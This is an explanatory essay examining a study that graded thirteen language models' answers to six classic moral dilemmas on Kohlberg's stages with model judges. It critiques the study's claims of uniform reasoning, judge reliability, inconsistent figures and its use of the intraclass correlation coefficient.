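# Do language models give the same moral reasoning to different dilemmas?

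## The claim that models reason alike about every dilemma

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six well-known moral dilemmas to thirteen large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Other models graded their reasons on a scale that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised for people. The grades were high, and each model's grades barely changed from one dilemma to another. The researchers concluded that a system with identical outputs for different inputs "is not reasoning about those inputs at all". They suspect that training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, a hypothesis they call moral ventriloquism.

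One can accept the grades and still doubt the conclusion. A magistrate who decides every case by the same few principles will give reasons of one kind, and most people would think well of her for it. Cross-dilemma uniformity means that a model's justifications, or their scores, are the same across morally different dilemmas. Problem-sensitivity means that a model's answers and reasons change when a morally relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does. A model can have both, so finding uniformity does not by itself rule out sensitivity.

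### The six dilemmas

Kasat and colleagues chose six cases to cover harm, fairness, property, authority and loyalty. They name the cases without printing the wording the models received, but all are familiar stories with a more or less standard form.

The Heinz dilemma comes from Kohlberg's interviews, and *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reprints it. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist asks $2,000 for a small dose of a drug whose radium cost him $200. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only about half the price. The druggist refuses to sell for less or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the lifeboat dilemma, an overloaded boat will sink with everyone aboard unless some of the passengers go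 over the side. In the truth-telling dilemma, a doctor must decide whether to tell a patient about a grave diagnosis when the news may harm the patient. The stolen food dilemma asks whether a person too poor to buy food may steal it for a hungry family. In the broken promise dilemma, someone has made a promise and now has a reason to break it.

Some of these dilemmas are similar. Heinz and the food thief both set urgent need against another person's property, so a careful reasoner should say similar things about them, allowing for the druggist's pricing and how near death anyone is. In both the trolley and the lifeboat, some people die so that others live, but only in the lifeboat is everyone in the same danger, so that somebody has to find a fair way of choosing among them. The doctor's problem is about honesty and who gets to decide what a patient knows. In the promise case, unlike the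 others, the obligation exists only because the person made a promise.

So how much two answers should overlap depends on which dilemmas are being compared. It would be unremarkable for a model to give nearly the same reasons for Heinz and the food thief, but odd for it to do so for the trolley and the promise.

### Verdict, justification and score

A test of this kind produces a verdict, a justification and a score. The verdict is the action the model chooses or recommends, such as stealing the drug or telling the patient. The justification is the reasons the model gives for that verdict. The score is a number or label that a rater later assigns to the justification, and it records only one feature of the text.

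Research on the moral abilities of models has focused mainly on verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that all but one evaluated verdicts, while 33 asked models for justifications and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None checked whether a model's verdict was based on its stated reasons. A justification can therefore score well without anyone knowing whether it affected the verdict.

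The same text can also be scored in many ways. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, examined whether models' reasoning on trolley problems appealed to consequences or to duties. An answer about saving five lives and one about never using a person as a means would score very differently on that measure, but might score similarly on a measure of moral maturity.

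Verdicts can also differ between dilemmas when scores barely do. In the data of Kasat and colleagues, nearly every model favoured breaking the rule in the trolley case and nearly every model kept to it in the doctor's case, although the scores for their reasons hardly differed. The phrase "identical outputs" therefore fits the scores but not the verdicts, and deciding whether it fits the justifications requires separate evidence.

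### Kohlberg's six stages

Kohlberg began with 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, and later interviewed younger children, delinquents, and boys and girls from other cities and countries. The interviewer asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, then whether he had a right to steal it, whether he was violating the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Kohlberg cared little whether a child approved of the theft. He sorted the replies by the form of the reasoning and arrived at six stages on three levels.

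| Level | Stage | What a reason at this stage appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-conventional | 1. Obedience and punishment | What authorities permit and what they punish |
| Pre-conventional | 2. Individualism and exchange | One's own interests, and fair trades of favours |
| Conventional | 3. Good interpersonal relationships | Good motives and the expectations of family and community |
| Conventional | 4. Maintaining the social order | Law, duty and the need to keep society working |
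| Post-conventional | 5. Social contract and individual rights | Rights and procedures that a good society would uphold |
| Post-conventional | 6. Universal principles | Justice and equal respect for every person |

Crain quotes interviewees at several of these stages. A boy at Stage 2 considered only Heinz's own interests, saying that Heinz might steal the drug because he could need his wife at home to look after the children, or might decide against it because he might not be able to stand the prison term. A subject at Stage 4 said that if everybody set up his own beliefs about right and wrong, "then I think you would have chaos". A young man at Stage 5 said that a husband has a duty to save his wife, because "Life is more important than property", and that Heinz should do as much for a stranger. He still wanted the judge to punish Heinz lightly, to preserve the law.

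People at the same stage can reach different verdicts. Most children at Stage 1 condemn Heinz's theft because thieves get punished, but another child at that stage might allow it because Heinz asked first and took nothing big, and so won't get punished. Kohlberg (1971), in *Stages of Moral Development*, uses the same point to explain how cultures can disagree while their members reason alike. Two children at Stage 4 may both be thinking about the social order, yet one opposes fighting because constant fighting would bring anarchy, while the other defends it because a society whose members never stood up for their honour would fall apart.

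The words people use also don't determine their stage. Crain explains that people at Stage 4 often talk about a right to life, but they base that right on the authority of their religion or social group. People at Stage 5 try to work out for themselves what any society ought to value. Kohlberg insisted that raters consider the reasoning behind such terms, and his interviewers could ask another question when an answer left that reasoning unclear.

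Kohlberg and his colleagues had not been finding subjects who reasoned consistently at Stage 6, and he decided that his dilemmas could not separate it from Stage 5. He removed Stage 6 from the scoring manual, at least for the time being, and counted every post-conventional answer as Stage 5. Kasat and colleagues use all six stages, so they distinguish Stage 5 from Stage 6 in models' answers, which Kohlberg had given up trying to do with dilemmas like these.

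### What a model judge does

Researchers first applied Kohlberg's ideas to language models without grading free text. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) used a multiple-choice questionnaire from the Kohlberg tradition that gives respondents ready-made considerations. Free-text answers carry more information, but somebody has to read them. In the survey by Snoswell and colleagues, nearly all the papers that graded the quality of reasoning used human graders.

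Kasat and colleagues instead used a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. They gave the judge each tested model's answer to the dilemma and instructed it to classify the answer by Kohlberg's framework. The judge returned a stage, a confidence score and a short explanation, and it could add a second stage when an answer fell near the border between two stages.

Rating instructions for this sort of work can be brief. *EMNLP* (2025), a study of models in the role of teachers, gives its raters roughly a line for each stage. It describes Stage 4 reasoning as focused on law, authority and social order, and Stage 5 reasoning as treating laws as social contracts guided by fairness. A human or machine rater using that description can easily award Stage 5 to any text that mentions fairness and the social contract. It is harder to tell whether the argument depends on those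 ideas, and there is no interviewer to ask a follow-up question.

Kasat and colleagues concede that their judges had been through training that rewards talk of rights and dignity, and might respond to such talk wherever it appears. As a check, they compared three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, and found that the average stages were close. But close averages are weaker evidence than agreement on individual answers, and judges that share a bias would agree anyway. Kasat and colleagues also argue that uniform inflation of the grades cannot explain the sameness across dilemmas. This is true if a judge adds the same amount to every grade, but not if it lifts every answer that mentions rights to the top of the scale, where there is little room for differences. They recommend that later work compare the scores with human ratings, which would help to settle the point.

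### Three kinds of consistency

People call a reasoner consistent for quite different reasons, and the word causes a good deal of confusion here.

Consistency can mean giving the same answer to one case when it is reworded or asked again. Few people dispute that this is desirable, but models have not always managed it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, reports a 2024 experiment in which leading models, now old, gave consistent answers only 60–80% of the time across different formulations of the same dilemma. Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, ran a Kohlberg-based questionnaire ten times on each of four chatbots and found Claude 4 the most consistent and ChatGPT 4o the least. Because results like these measure how stable a model's answers to fixed material are, they don't show whether it treats different dilemmas,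 such as Heinz and the lifeboat, alike.

Consistency can also mean applying the same principles to different cases. Snoswell and colleagues say a reasonable agent should be consistent across morally similar situations, and they argue that a justification has value only if the agent would treat the same consideration as binding in other cases like it. MINT Lab describes a test that two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, failed. Their ratings of abstract values accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgments of concrete cases, compared with 17% to 38% in people. Applying a principle faithfully also requires attention to the facts, because they determine whether the principle is relevant. For example, the principle that life outweighs property supports Heinz stealing the drug, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to get out of a promise.

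The remaining sense of consistency is producing the same content whatever the dilemma. A model would be consistent in this sense, but useless, if it answered every dilemma by saying that we must balance competing values and respect the dignity of everyone concerned. Kasat and colleagues believe they have found this kind of consistency in language models.

A model would get uniform stage scores if it applied steady principles to each case, but also if it recited the same content every time. Kohlberg expected people to reason at much the same stage across dilemmas, and took such consistency as a sign that his stages were general patterns of thought. But a model could reverse its verdict on the Heinz dilemma when the wording changes and still get the same score, by defending both verdicts in the language of rights.

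Two invented answers make the difference easier to see. The first is about Heinz.

> This is a hard case. The druggist's property matters, but the woman will die without the drug, and nobody can undo her death. Heinz should take the drug and accept the penalty.

The second, also invented, is about a woman who promised to help a friend move house on Saturday and then got a ticket to a concert.

> This is a hard case, with real claims on both sides. The concert matters to her, but her friend turned down other help because she gave her word, and only he can release her from it. She should keep the promise.

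The two answers open with the same sentence, concede one side in the same way and end with a "should" statement. A judge could well put both at Stage 5, since the Heinz answer ranks a life above property and the concert answer relies on a promise, and Kohlberg describes free agreement and contract as what binds people outside the law at that stage. But neither answer's reason applies to the other dilemma, because Heinz has made no promise and nobody dies if the woman goes to her concert. The argument for stealing the drug would fail if it only cured hay fever, and the argument for missing the concert would fail if the friend's brother was coming to help with a van. Only the opening sentence would still apply after both changes, and it would fit the other four dilemmas equally well.

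## The study that scored thirteen models by moral stage

Kasat and colleagues tested thirteen models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and the much smaller Ministral 8B. Each model answered all six dilemmas under three kinds of prompt. One only asked for a response, one told the model to reason step by step before answering, and one asked it to respond as a moral philosopher. The researchers collected three answers from each model for every combination of dilemma and prompt, which should make 702 answers, though they report only that there were more than 600.

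A judge model then assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages. The researchers reported that 55% of the answers were at Stage 5 and 31% at Stage 6, so 86% were post-conventional. Another 10% were at Stage 4 and 4% were lower. In the human norms they use for comparison, about half of responses are at Stage 4 and only a fifth are above it.

Average scores differed little between models, ranging from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for Qwen3-235B Thinking. They differed even less between prompts, averaging 5.20 for the plain question, 5.48 for step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 for the moral philosopher prompt.

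Kasat and colleagues compared the three prompts with a Friedman test, which ranks them against one another repeatedly and checks whether any prompt ranks higher more consistently than chance would explain. They got p = 0.15, meaning that if the prompts made no difference, chance would still produce a pattern at least this consistent about 15% of the time. They conclude that post-conventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out", which is a strong reading of a non-significant result. Answers to the philosopher prompt scored 0.41 points higher than answers to the plain question, a bigger gap than any between two dilemmas, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. None of the prompts gave a model any reason to answer at a lower stage. Asking it to answer as a frightened ten-year-old would have been a better test of whether prompting can change the stage.

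### What the models chose

Kasat and colleagues also sorted the verdicts into rule-breaking and rule-following. Set beside the average scores, they look like this:

| Dilemma | Mean stage | Verdicts across all models |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley problem | 5.61 | Nearly all break the rule |
| Heinz | 5.54 | Mixed |
| Lifeboat | 5.47 | Mixed |
| Broken promise | 5.40 | Nearly all break the rule |
| Doctor and patient | 5.32 | Nearly all follow the rule |
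| Stolen food | 5.28 | Nearly all break the rule |

The scores in the last two rows differ by only 0.04 points, but the verdicts are opposite. In a caption, the researchers conclude that the nature of the dilemma, not the model, drives the choice of action. Elsewhere they write that models produce "a fixed rhetorical register regardless of the stimulus". Both statements can be true if "register" means only how a model justifies its choice, but then the argument from identical outputs applies at most to the justifications.

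But the verdicts may vary for shallow reasons, because these cases are famous and a model may have learned the popular answer to each along with the story. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025) raise this worry about their own results in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*. They gave several classic dilemmas to eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found that the models readily recognised the trolley and Heinz cases and could describe the standard controversies. They warn that such cases may prompt well-rehearsed summaries instead of making a model work out a judgment.

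Still, those models gave different reasons in different cases. Seven of the eight would pull the lever to divert the trolley, mostly to minimise harm. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro would push a person off a footbridge to stop it. Six refused, and several of them objected to killing someone intentionally or using a person as an instrument. Mistral's model declined to choose in either version. In the Heinz dilemma, most of the models appealed to the value of life over property, and in the lifeboat case most talked about who would be useful to the survivors. This pattern counts against the idea that the models have one justification for everything, but it doesn't show whether they were reasoning, because a model reciting a learned answer to each case could produce the same pattern.

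All eight models in the study by Neuman and colleagues defended Heinz's theft, whereas the thirteen that Kasat and colleagues tested gave mixed verdicts. Neuman and colleagues pressed their models for a clear choice, and they attribute the unanimity partly to their wording, in which the drug is sure to work, the price is exploitative and Heinz has no lawful options left. A different wording, or no pressure to decide, could easily produce a split. Details matter in the promise case too. Nearly every model would break the promise, but whether that is sensible depends on what the promise was and what came up.

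### Moral decoupling

Besides the uniform scores, Kasat and colleagues report a mismatch between reasons and actions that they call moral decoupling. It occurs when a model gives a Stage 5 or 6 justification but chooses an action more consistent with Stage 3 or 4. They regard this as a failure of logic and as the most direct sign that the models' mature language doesn't reflect mature moral reasoning.

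They measured how closely the stage of the reasoning goes with the choice of action overall using Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (knowing one is no help in guessing the other) to 1 (knowing one is enough to determine the other). They found V = 0.61, a strong association, and take it to mean that reasons and actions broadly match in most models. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

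The difficulty is that Kohlberg's theory assigns stages to the reasons for actions, not to the actions themselves. Nisan and Koriat (1989), in *Moral justification of acts judged to be morally right*, note that the scoring manual gives sample justifications at every stage for both choices in each dilemma. So someone could make a Stage 5 argument against stealing the drug, for example that the druggist has rights too and that a fair society changes bad laws through its legislature.

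Kasat and colleagues seem to treat breaking the rule as the high-stage action. One of their charts is headed "Principled (Rule-Breaking) Actions" and has a dashed line marking the expected link between post-conventional reasoning and breaking rules. By that standard, the doctor's dilemma would produce decoupling in almost every model. A model might say the doctor should tell the patient the truth because the patient has a right to make decisions about her own life. That reason is post-conventional, while the verdict follows a rule against deceiving patients. The answer is still coherent because the reason directly supports the verdict.

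In their defence, stage and choice are somewhat related in people. Nisan and Koriat cite earlier work, some of it Kohlberg's own, in which people at higher stages tended to make different choices from people at lower ones, although the correlation was far from perfect and didn't hold for every dilemma. Some critics took even this correlation as a sign that Kohlberg's scoring had failed to separate the form of an argument from its conclusion.

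Nisan and Koriat also ran an experiment in which 49 high-school pupils said which of two actions was right in each of ten dilemmas. A month later, the pupils wrote the best defence they could of a given action in eight of those dilemmas. In four of the eight, it was the action they had rejected. Two raters who didn't know the pupils' original choices scored the defences. On average, pupils argued a little under a quarter of a stage higher for the actions they had chosen than for those they had rejected.

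In every dilemma, pupils gave higher-stage arguments for one of the two actions, whether or not they favoured it. That action was the theft in a dilemma about stealing medicine, and telling the truth in a dilemma about honesty. So even if some actions go with better arguments, breaking the rule isn't reliably one of them, and any claim that an action is low-stage needs evidence from that particular dilemma.

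A study could look for real incoherence, where a model's verdict contradicts its reason. An example would be an answer whose reason is that a life always outweighs property but whose verdict is that Heinz should not steal the drug. Finding such cases requires checking whether the argument supports the conclusion, which can be done without stage labels. Kasat and colleagues suggest a similar test for future work, using pairs of dilemmas in which the high-sounding response conflicts with the logically correct action. Their current results don't show how many of the decoupled answers were contradictory in this way.

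### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the paper's numbers can't all be right. The calculations that follow use its published figures but don't appear in it.

In the overall distribution, 14% of answers are below Stage 5. But in the breakdown by model, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o have any answers below Stage 5, about 11% each, all at Stage 4. If every model contributed equally, less than 2% of all answers would be below Stage 5, and the post-conventional share would be about 98%, not 86%.

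The averages conflict as well. The overall mean is 5.12 when calculated from the share of answers at each stage, 5.38 when averaged across the thirteen models, 5.43 across the three prompts and 5.44 across the six dilemmas. Since every model answered every dilemma under every prompt, these four means should be equal, apart from rounding. The difference between 5.12 and 5.44 is almost as large as the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring dilemmas, and the researchers treat that difference between dilemmas as too small to matter.

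One possible explanation is that the tables use different sets of scores. Kasat and colleagues analyse the effect of model size using 234 observations, one for each combination of model, dilemma and prompt. The model averages fit this, because each could come from eighteen whole-number scores (six dilemmas times three prompts). The prompt averages don't, because each should come from 78 scores, and no 78 whole numbers average 5.20, 5.48 or 5.61. The prompt averages could come from all 702 answers, but the researchers don't explain how three answers became one observation in the model-size analysis.

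They also report an average entropy of 1.82 bits. Entropy measures how widely a model's answers spread over the six stages, from 0 bits if they are all at one stage to 2.58 if they are evenly divided. The pooled distribution works out at only 1.55 bits, and with equal numbers of answers per model, the average for individual models can't be higher than the pooled entropy. The 1.82 figure is even harder to reconcile with the breakdown by model, in which no model uses more than three stages, because three stages allow at most 1.58 bits.

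The comparison with people has a similar problem. One caption lists the models' divergences from the human distribution as about 0.20 to 0.76, where 0 means no difference, but another states that they all exceed 0.60.

This doesn't change the broad finding that the judges gave mostly high stages, since the great majority of answers are at Stage 5 or 6 on either count. But it does affect how to read the small gaps between dilemmas. If 98% of the answers are at one of two stages, the scale has in practice only two values. A mean of 5.28 then implies that roughly 28% of the answers about stolen food reached Stage 6, and a mean of 5.61 implies about 61% for the trolley problem. Even a gap of a third of a point would mean that Stage 6 was about twice as common for the trolley problem as for stolen food.

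That difference is meaningful only if the judges can tell Stage 5 from Stage 6, a distinction that Crain reports Kohlberg himself stopped making. If they can, the models' justifications vary a fair amount with the dilemma. Otherwise, almost every answer has in effect received the same score, and the test is poorly suited to detecting differences in the underlying reasoning.

### Whether to trust the judges

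Kasat and colleagues report high agreement between the judges because their average scores were similar, at 5.42 for GPT-4, 5.47 for Claude Sonnet and 5.35 for Llama-3. But two judges can have the same average and still disagree about every answer. If one gives Stage 5 to the first fifty answers and Stage 6 to the next fifty, and the other does the reverse, both average 5.5. Nisan and Koriat compared their two human raters' scores directly and found a correlation of 0.87.

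The spread that the researchers give for each judge, around 0.3, also suggests that the judge table summarises averages of some sort, perhaps one per model. Whole-number scores that average about 5.4 must have a standard deviation of nearly 0.5 or more. Averaging hides disagreements about particular answers.

The judges also reported their confidence, which averaged 0.87 for answers at Stages 5 and 6 and 0.71 for the rare answers at Stages 3 and 4. Kasat and colleagues infer that the scoring is most reliable for the most common stages. But high confidence doesn't show that the scores are accurate, because a judge that had learned to associate moral language with Stage 5 would report equally high confidence when it was wrong.

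Some of the evidence supports the judges, because it shows that they weren't simply matching keywords. Kasat and colleagues checked how often answers contained the typical keywords of the stage they had been assigned. Nearly all Stage 6 answers did, but for Stage 5 the rate ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 100%. The judges must therefore have assigned Stage 5 to many answers that lacked its standard vocabulary.

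It is less clear whether they rewarded elaborate prose. In an appendix, the researchers report that semantic density and syntactic complexity both predict post-conventional scores, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.55, but in the caption to a chart of the same kind of data they write that surface elaboration has no significant correlation with stage. Another caption describes a regression that uses eight features of the models' prose to explain thirteen model averages. That is far too many features for so few models, and the overall result wasn't significant.

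Kasat and colleagues anticipate the objection that their judges inflate the scores. They point to the sameness across dilemmas, and argue that decoupling is less vulnerable to inflation because it compares a reason and an action within a single response. But it isn't obviously less vulnerable, because if a judge raises every justification to Stage 5 or 6, every action the researchers class as low-stage will come with a high-stage justification, and the model will look incoherent even if it isn't.

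They also consider an objection of circularity. Developers train chatbots to talk about rights, fairness and avoiding harm, and Kohlberg's highest stages cover much the same things. A model may therefore score well just because it was trained to talk about what the scale ranks highest, in which case a high score is no evidence of empty rhetoric or of anything else about its reasoning. In reply, they cite Qwen3-30B Coder, a programming model that they say had less moral training. It used a sparser moral vocabulary and, they say, had a lower mean stage than its general-purpose counterparts. They also cite the reasoning models DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, which they say scored highest but used a different vocabulary from other models of their size.

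The researchers' table of model averages gives this reply little support. The coding model scored 5.33, higher than six of the other models and well above Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model of similar size, at 5.00. It looks low only against Qwen3-80B, at 5.67. DeepSeek R1, one of the two models that were supposed to score highest, also scored 5.33, the same as the coding model, which was supposed to score lower. The researchers do say that fully separating the explanations remains an open problem, and that their behavioural evidence can't prove what training did.

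### Earlier stage tests of models

Researchers had been measuring models against Kohlberg's stages since 2023, mostly with the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire by the psychologist James Rest. The respondent reads a dilemma, gives a verdict, and then ranks the four most important of twelve considerations. Each consideration belongs to a stage or is a decoy. The main result, the P-score, measures how much weight the respondent gives to post-conventional considerations. A post-conventional consideration earns 40 points if ranked first, 30 if second, 20 if third and 10 if fourth. Someone for whom only the first and third choices were post-conventional would score 60.

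In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay and colleagues gave this test to seven models. They used five of Rest's dilemmas and wrote four new ones that couldn't have been in the models' training data. They shuffled the options and considerations into 48 versions of each dilemma so that a model couldn't score well by favouring certain positions in a list. GPT-3 scored 29.84, about what random ranking would score, and it often picked the first, third, fifth and seventh items. GPT-4 scored highest, at 55.68, which is within the usual range for graduate students. These models are long out of date, but the study is useful because it reports scores for each dilemma.

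Those scores varied considerably between dilemmas. All the models did poorly on a case about reporting an escaped prisoner who has since led an exemplary life, and on one about hiring a minority applicant in a prejudiced community. Most did well on a case about censoring a student newspaper. GPT-4 averaged 55.68 over all nine dilemmas and 58.81 without the prisoner case, which implies a score of about 31 on that case. Random ranking would score 25. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on the newspaper case and badly on a new dilemma about a tenant who hides his meat-eating from vegetarian neighbours.

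Part of the variation comes from the test. Some dilemmas offer three post-conventional considerations and others four, so the highest possible score is 90 in some and 100 in others. The models' answers also changed between runs. But a ten-point difference in the maximum score can't account for GPT-4's result on the dilemma about the prisoner. The hiring case also shows that models can agree on what to do and still rank the reasons poorly, as all of them did.

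Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, repeated the test on three models in English and five other languages. The models scored substantially lower in Hindi and Swahili, although translating a dilemma shouldn't change what is right. ChatGPT's score in Hindi was no better than chance. The models' verdicts often differed between English and Russian, even though scores were high in both. This fits Kohlberg's claim that people at the same stage can disagree about what to do, except that here the differing verdicts came from the same model.

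Other studies report only totals. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) describes a brief trial in which ChatGPT took a shortened, three-dilemma version of the test and scored similarly to undergraduates. Neuman and colleagues asked their eight models to estimate how much of their own moral reasoning belonged at each stage. The models put most of it at Stages 5 and 6 and spread human reasoning more widely across the stages. The researchers treat this as evidence of how models present themselves, not as a measurement of their reasoning.

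The newest results from the questionnaire come from Han and Chua, who tested four chatbots. Average P-scores ranged from 57.6 for Claude 4.1 to 63.8 for ChatGPT 5. The scoring classed all four as firmly post-conventional, but well over a third of the points went to other kinds of reasoning. For Claude 4, about 21 points in 100 went to personal interests and relationships and about 16 to law and social order. The lower stages had a much larger share here than the judges found in free text.

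The two methods would score even the same reasoner differently. Ranking four considerations lets a respondent show that a lower-stage one matters somewhat, whereas a judge who must choose one main stage for a whole essay may base that choice on its highest-stage passage. For example, someone can worry about Heinz going to prison and still write a Stage 5 answer. This may be one reason the 2023 questionnaire scores varied with the dilemma while the judges' scores barely did, but the models were also different, and a fair comparison would give the same models both tests. Han and Chua used five dilemmas, including a father's theft of food in a famine and a doctor's decision about a fatal dose of painkiller, but they did not publish separate scores for each dilemma.

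## What the consistency coefficient measures

Kasat and colleagues call their models' consistency "near-robotic" mainly on the basis of an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which they report as above 0.90 for every model. An ICC compares the variation a researcher cares about with all the variation counted in a table of scores, and it usually falls between 0 and 1. Medical researchers use it to check their measurements. If several nurses take the same patients' blood pressure, a high ICC means that the readings vary much more between patients than for any one patient. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows a common convention in treating a value above 0.9 as excellent.

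A nurse whose readings are always ten points too high does not lower one version of the ICC. In the moral study, the models take the place of the patients and the dilemmas take the place of the nurses, so a dilemma that raises every model's score by a stage does not lower that version either.

### From a table of scores to a coefficient

In a table of the scores, each row is a model, each column is a dilemma, and each cell holds the stage that the model's answer received. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats each score in such a table as the sum of the overall average, a row amount, a column amount and a remainder. The row amount is how far the model tends to score above or below the others. The column amount is how far the dilemma raises or lowers every model's score. The remainder includes chance and any tendency of one model to do unusually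 well or badly on one dilemma.

Three quantities called mean squares capture how large these parts are. MS_rows is large when the models' averages differ, MS_columns is large when the dilemmas' averages differ, and MS_error reflects only the remainder. For n models and k dilemmas, the two versions of the coefficient that matter here are:

ICC(3,1) = (MS_rows − MS_error) / (MS_rows + (k − 1) × MS_error)

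ICC(2,1) = (MS_rows − MS_error) / (MS_rows + (k − 1) × MS_error + (k/n) × (MS_columns − MS_error))

ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1) both estimate the share of variance that comes from stable differences between models. ICC(2,1), the absolute-agreement form, includes differences between the dilemmas' averages in the total variance. ICC(3,1), the consistency form, leaves them out, so MS_columns doesn't appear in its formula. Neither form depends on the general level of the scores, so adding a stage to every cell changes neither coefficient. ICC(2,1) falls both when the dilemmas' averages differ more and when the residual variance grows, so you can't tell from a low value alone which is responsible.

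Leaving out the differences between columns is often sensible. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of stories, and the researchers used the consistency form to leave out any reader's constant preference for one position on the screen, since it doesn't affect comparisons between pairs. But in a study of whether models respond to different dilemmas, the differences between columns are part of what the researchers want to measure.

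### Two small tables

Suppose three models answer three dilemmas and receive these stages:

| | Dilemma A | Dilemma B | Dilemma C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The model averages differ from the overall average of 4 by 0, 1 and −1, and the squares of those differences add up to 2. Multiplying that sum by the number of columns (3) and dividing by the number of rows minus one (2) gives MS_rows = 3. The dilemma averages have the same spread, so MS_columns is also 3. The row and column averages predict every score exactly, so MS_error is 0. For example, Model 2 and Dilemma C are each one stage above average, which predicts the score of 6 that Model 2 gets on Dilemma C. ICC(3,1) is therefore 3/3 = 1.

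This is the highest possible value, yet every model moves two stages between Dilemma A and Dilemma C. That movement lowers ICC(2,1) to 3/(3 + 3) = 0.5. If the three models had instead scored 4, 5 and 3 on every dilemma, both coefficients would be 1. ICC(3,1), the consistency form, is therefore the same whether the models never change or all change by the same amount.

The opposite can happen too:

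| | Dilemma A | Dilemma B | Dilemma C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.33 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.33 |
| Average | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 |

ICC(3,1) is negative for these models, although most people would call them uniform because no score is more than a stage away from any other. The models have the same average score, so MS_rows is 0. MS_columns is also 0, so all the variation is in the remainder, where MS_error is 0.5. ICC(3,1) is then (0 − 0.5)/(0 + 2 × 0.5) = −0.5, the lowest value it can take with three dilemmas. A true share of variance can't be negative, and Liljequist and colleagues regard a negative ICC as an unlucky estimate, which is most likely in a small sample.

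ICC(3,1) measures whether the models keep their order and their distances from one another as the dilemma changes, so neither a high nor a low value shows whether the dilemmas make a difference. Liljequist and colleagues advise researchers to report both forms when the columns differ, and to test the columns with an F-test, which divides MS_columns by MS_error. The result should be near 1 if the columns make no difference.

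### What a value above 0.90 would require

The appendix to the moral study specifies ICC(3,1), with the models as rows and the dilemmas as columns. That design gives one coefficient for the whole table, but the main text and a bar chart report one for each model, all above 0.90.

Calculating a coefficient for a single model requires a table of that model's scores alone, and Kasat and colleagues don't describe one. A high value from either of the obvious tables would undermine their argument. If the rows were the three prompts and the columns the six dilemmas, a high value would mean that the prompts reliably produce different stages, which they deny. If the rows were the dilemmas and the columns repeated answers, it would mean that the model's score varies across the dilemmas in the same way each time.

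Two of the models have no defined coefficient of their own under any such arrangement. Every answer from Qwen3-235B Thinking was at Stage 6, and every answer from Qwen3-32B was at Stage 5. When all the scores in a table are the same, all the mean squares are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The coefficient is therefore a poor way to demonstrate uniformity, because it is undefined for the most uniform models in the study.

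Kasat and colleagues are also unclear about which form of the coefficient they used. In the caption to a chart of consistency against model size, they name ICC(2,1). They also describe the value for DeepSeek V3.1 there as "notably low" and the one for Ministral 8B as near-perfect. This is hard to reconcile with a bar chart on which every model exceeds 0.90, unless "low" means only just above 0.90. According to the guideline behind the convention about excellent values, researchers should also state the form they used and give a confidence interval, but Kasat and colleagues name two forms and give no interval.

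If the figure instead refers to the whole table and to ICC(3,1), as in the appendix, the published averages allow a rough check that the paper doesn't include. For the coefficient to reach 0.90, the variance left after accounting for the model and the dilemma must be at most one ninth of the variance between models. The thirteen model averages have a variance of about 0.067, so the remaining variance could be at most about 0.0075, which is a standard deviation of just under 0.09. Scores would therefore typically have to fall within a tenth of a stage of the value expected for that model and dilemma.

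Scores in whole stages can hardly be so regular. DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both average 5.5, and since all their answers were at Stage 5 or 6, every score is half a stage from the average. Averaging over the three prompts reduces this gap, but the closest that an average of three whole numbers can get to 5.5 is 5.33 or 5.67, so each cell in these models' rows would still be at least 0.17 from the row's average. These differences would stay out of the remainder only if other models' scores rose and fell on the same dilemmas, which would mean that the dilemmas were affecting the scores.

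The F-test supports the same conclusion. If the remainder were small enough for a coefficient of 0.90, the published dilemma averages would give an F of nearly 30, overwhelming evidence that the dilemmas differ. Dilemmas would then explain about twice as much variance as the remainder, whereas according to the appendix the coefficient means that they explain negligible variance. ICC(2,1) couldn't reach 0.90 either, because the spread between the dilemma averages would limit it to about 0.8 even with no remainder.

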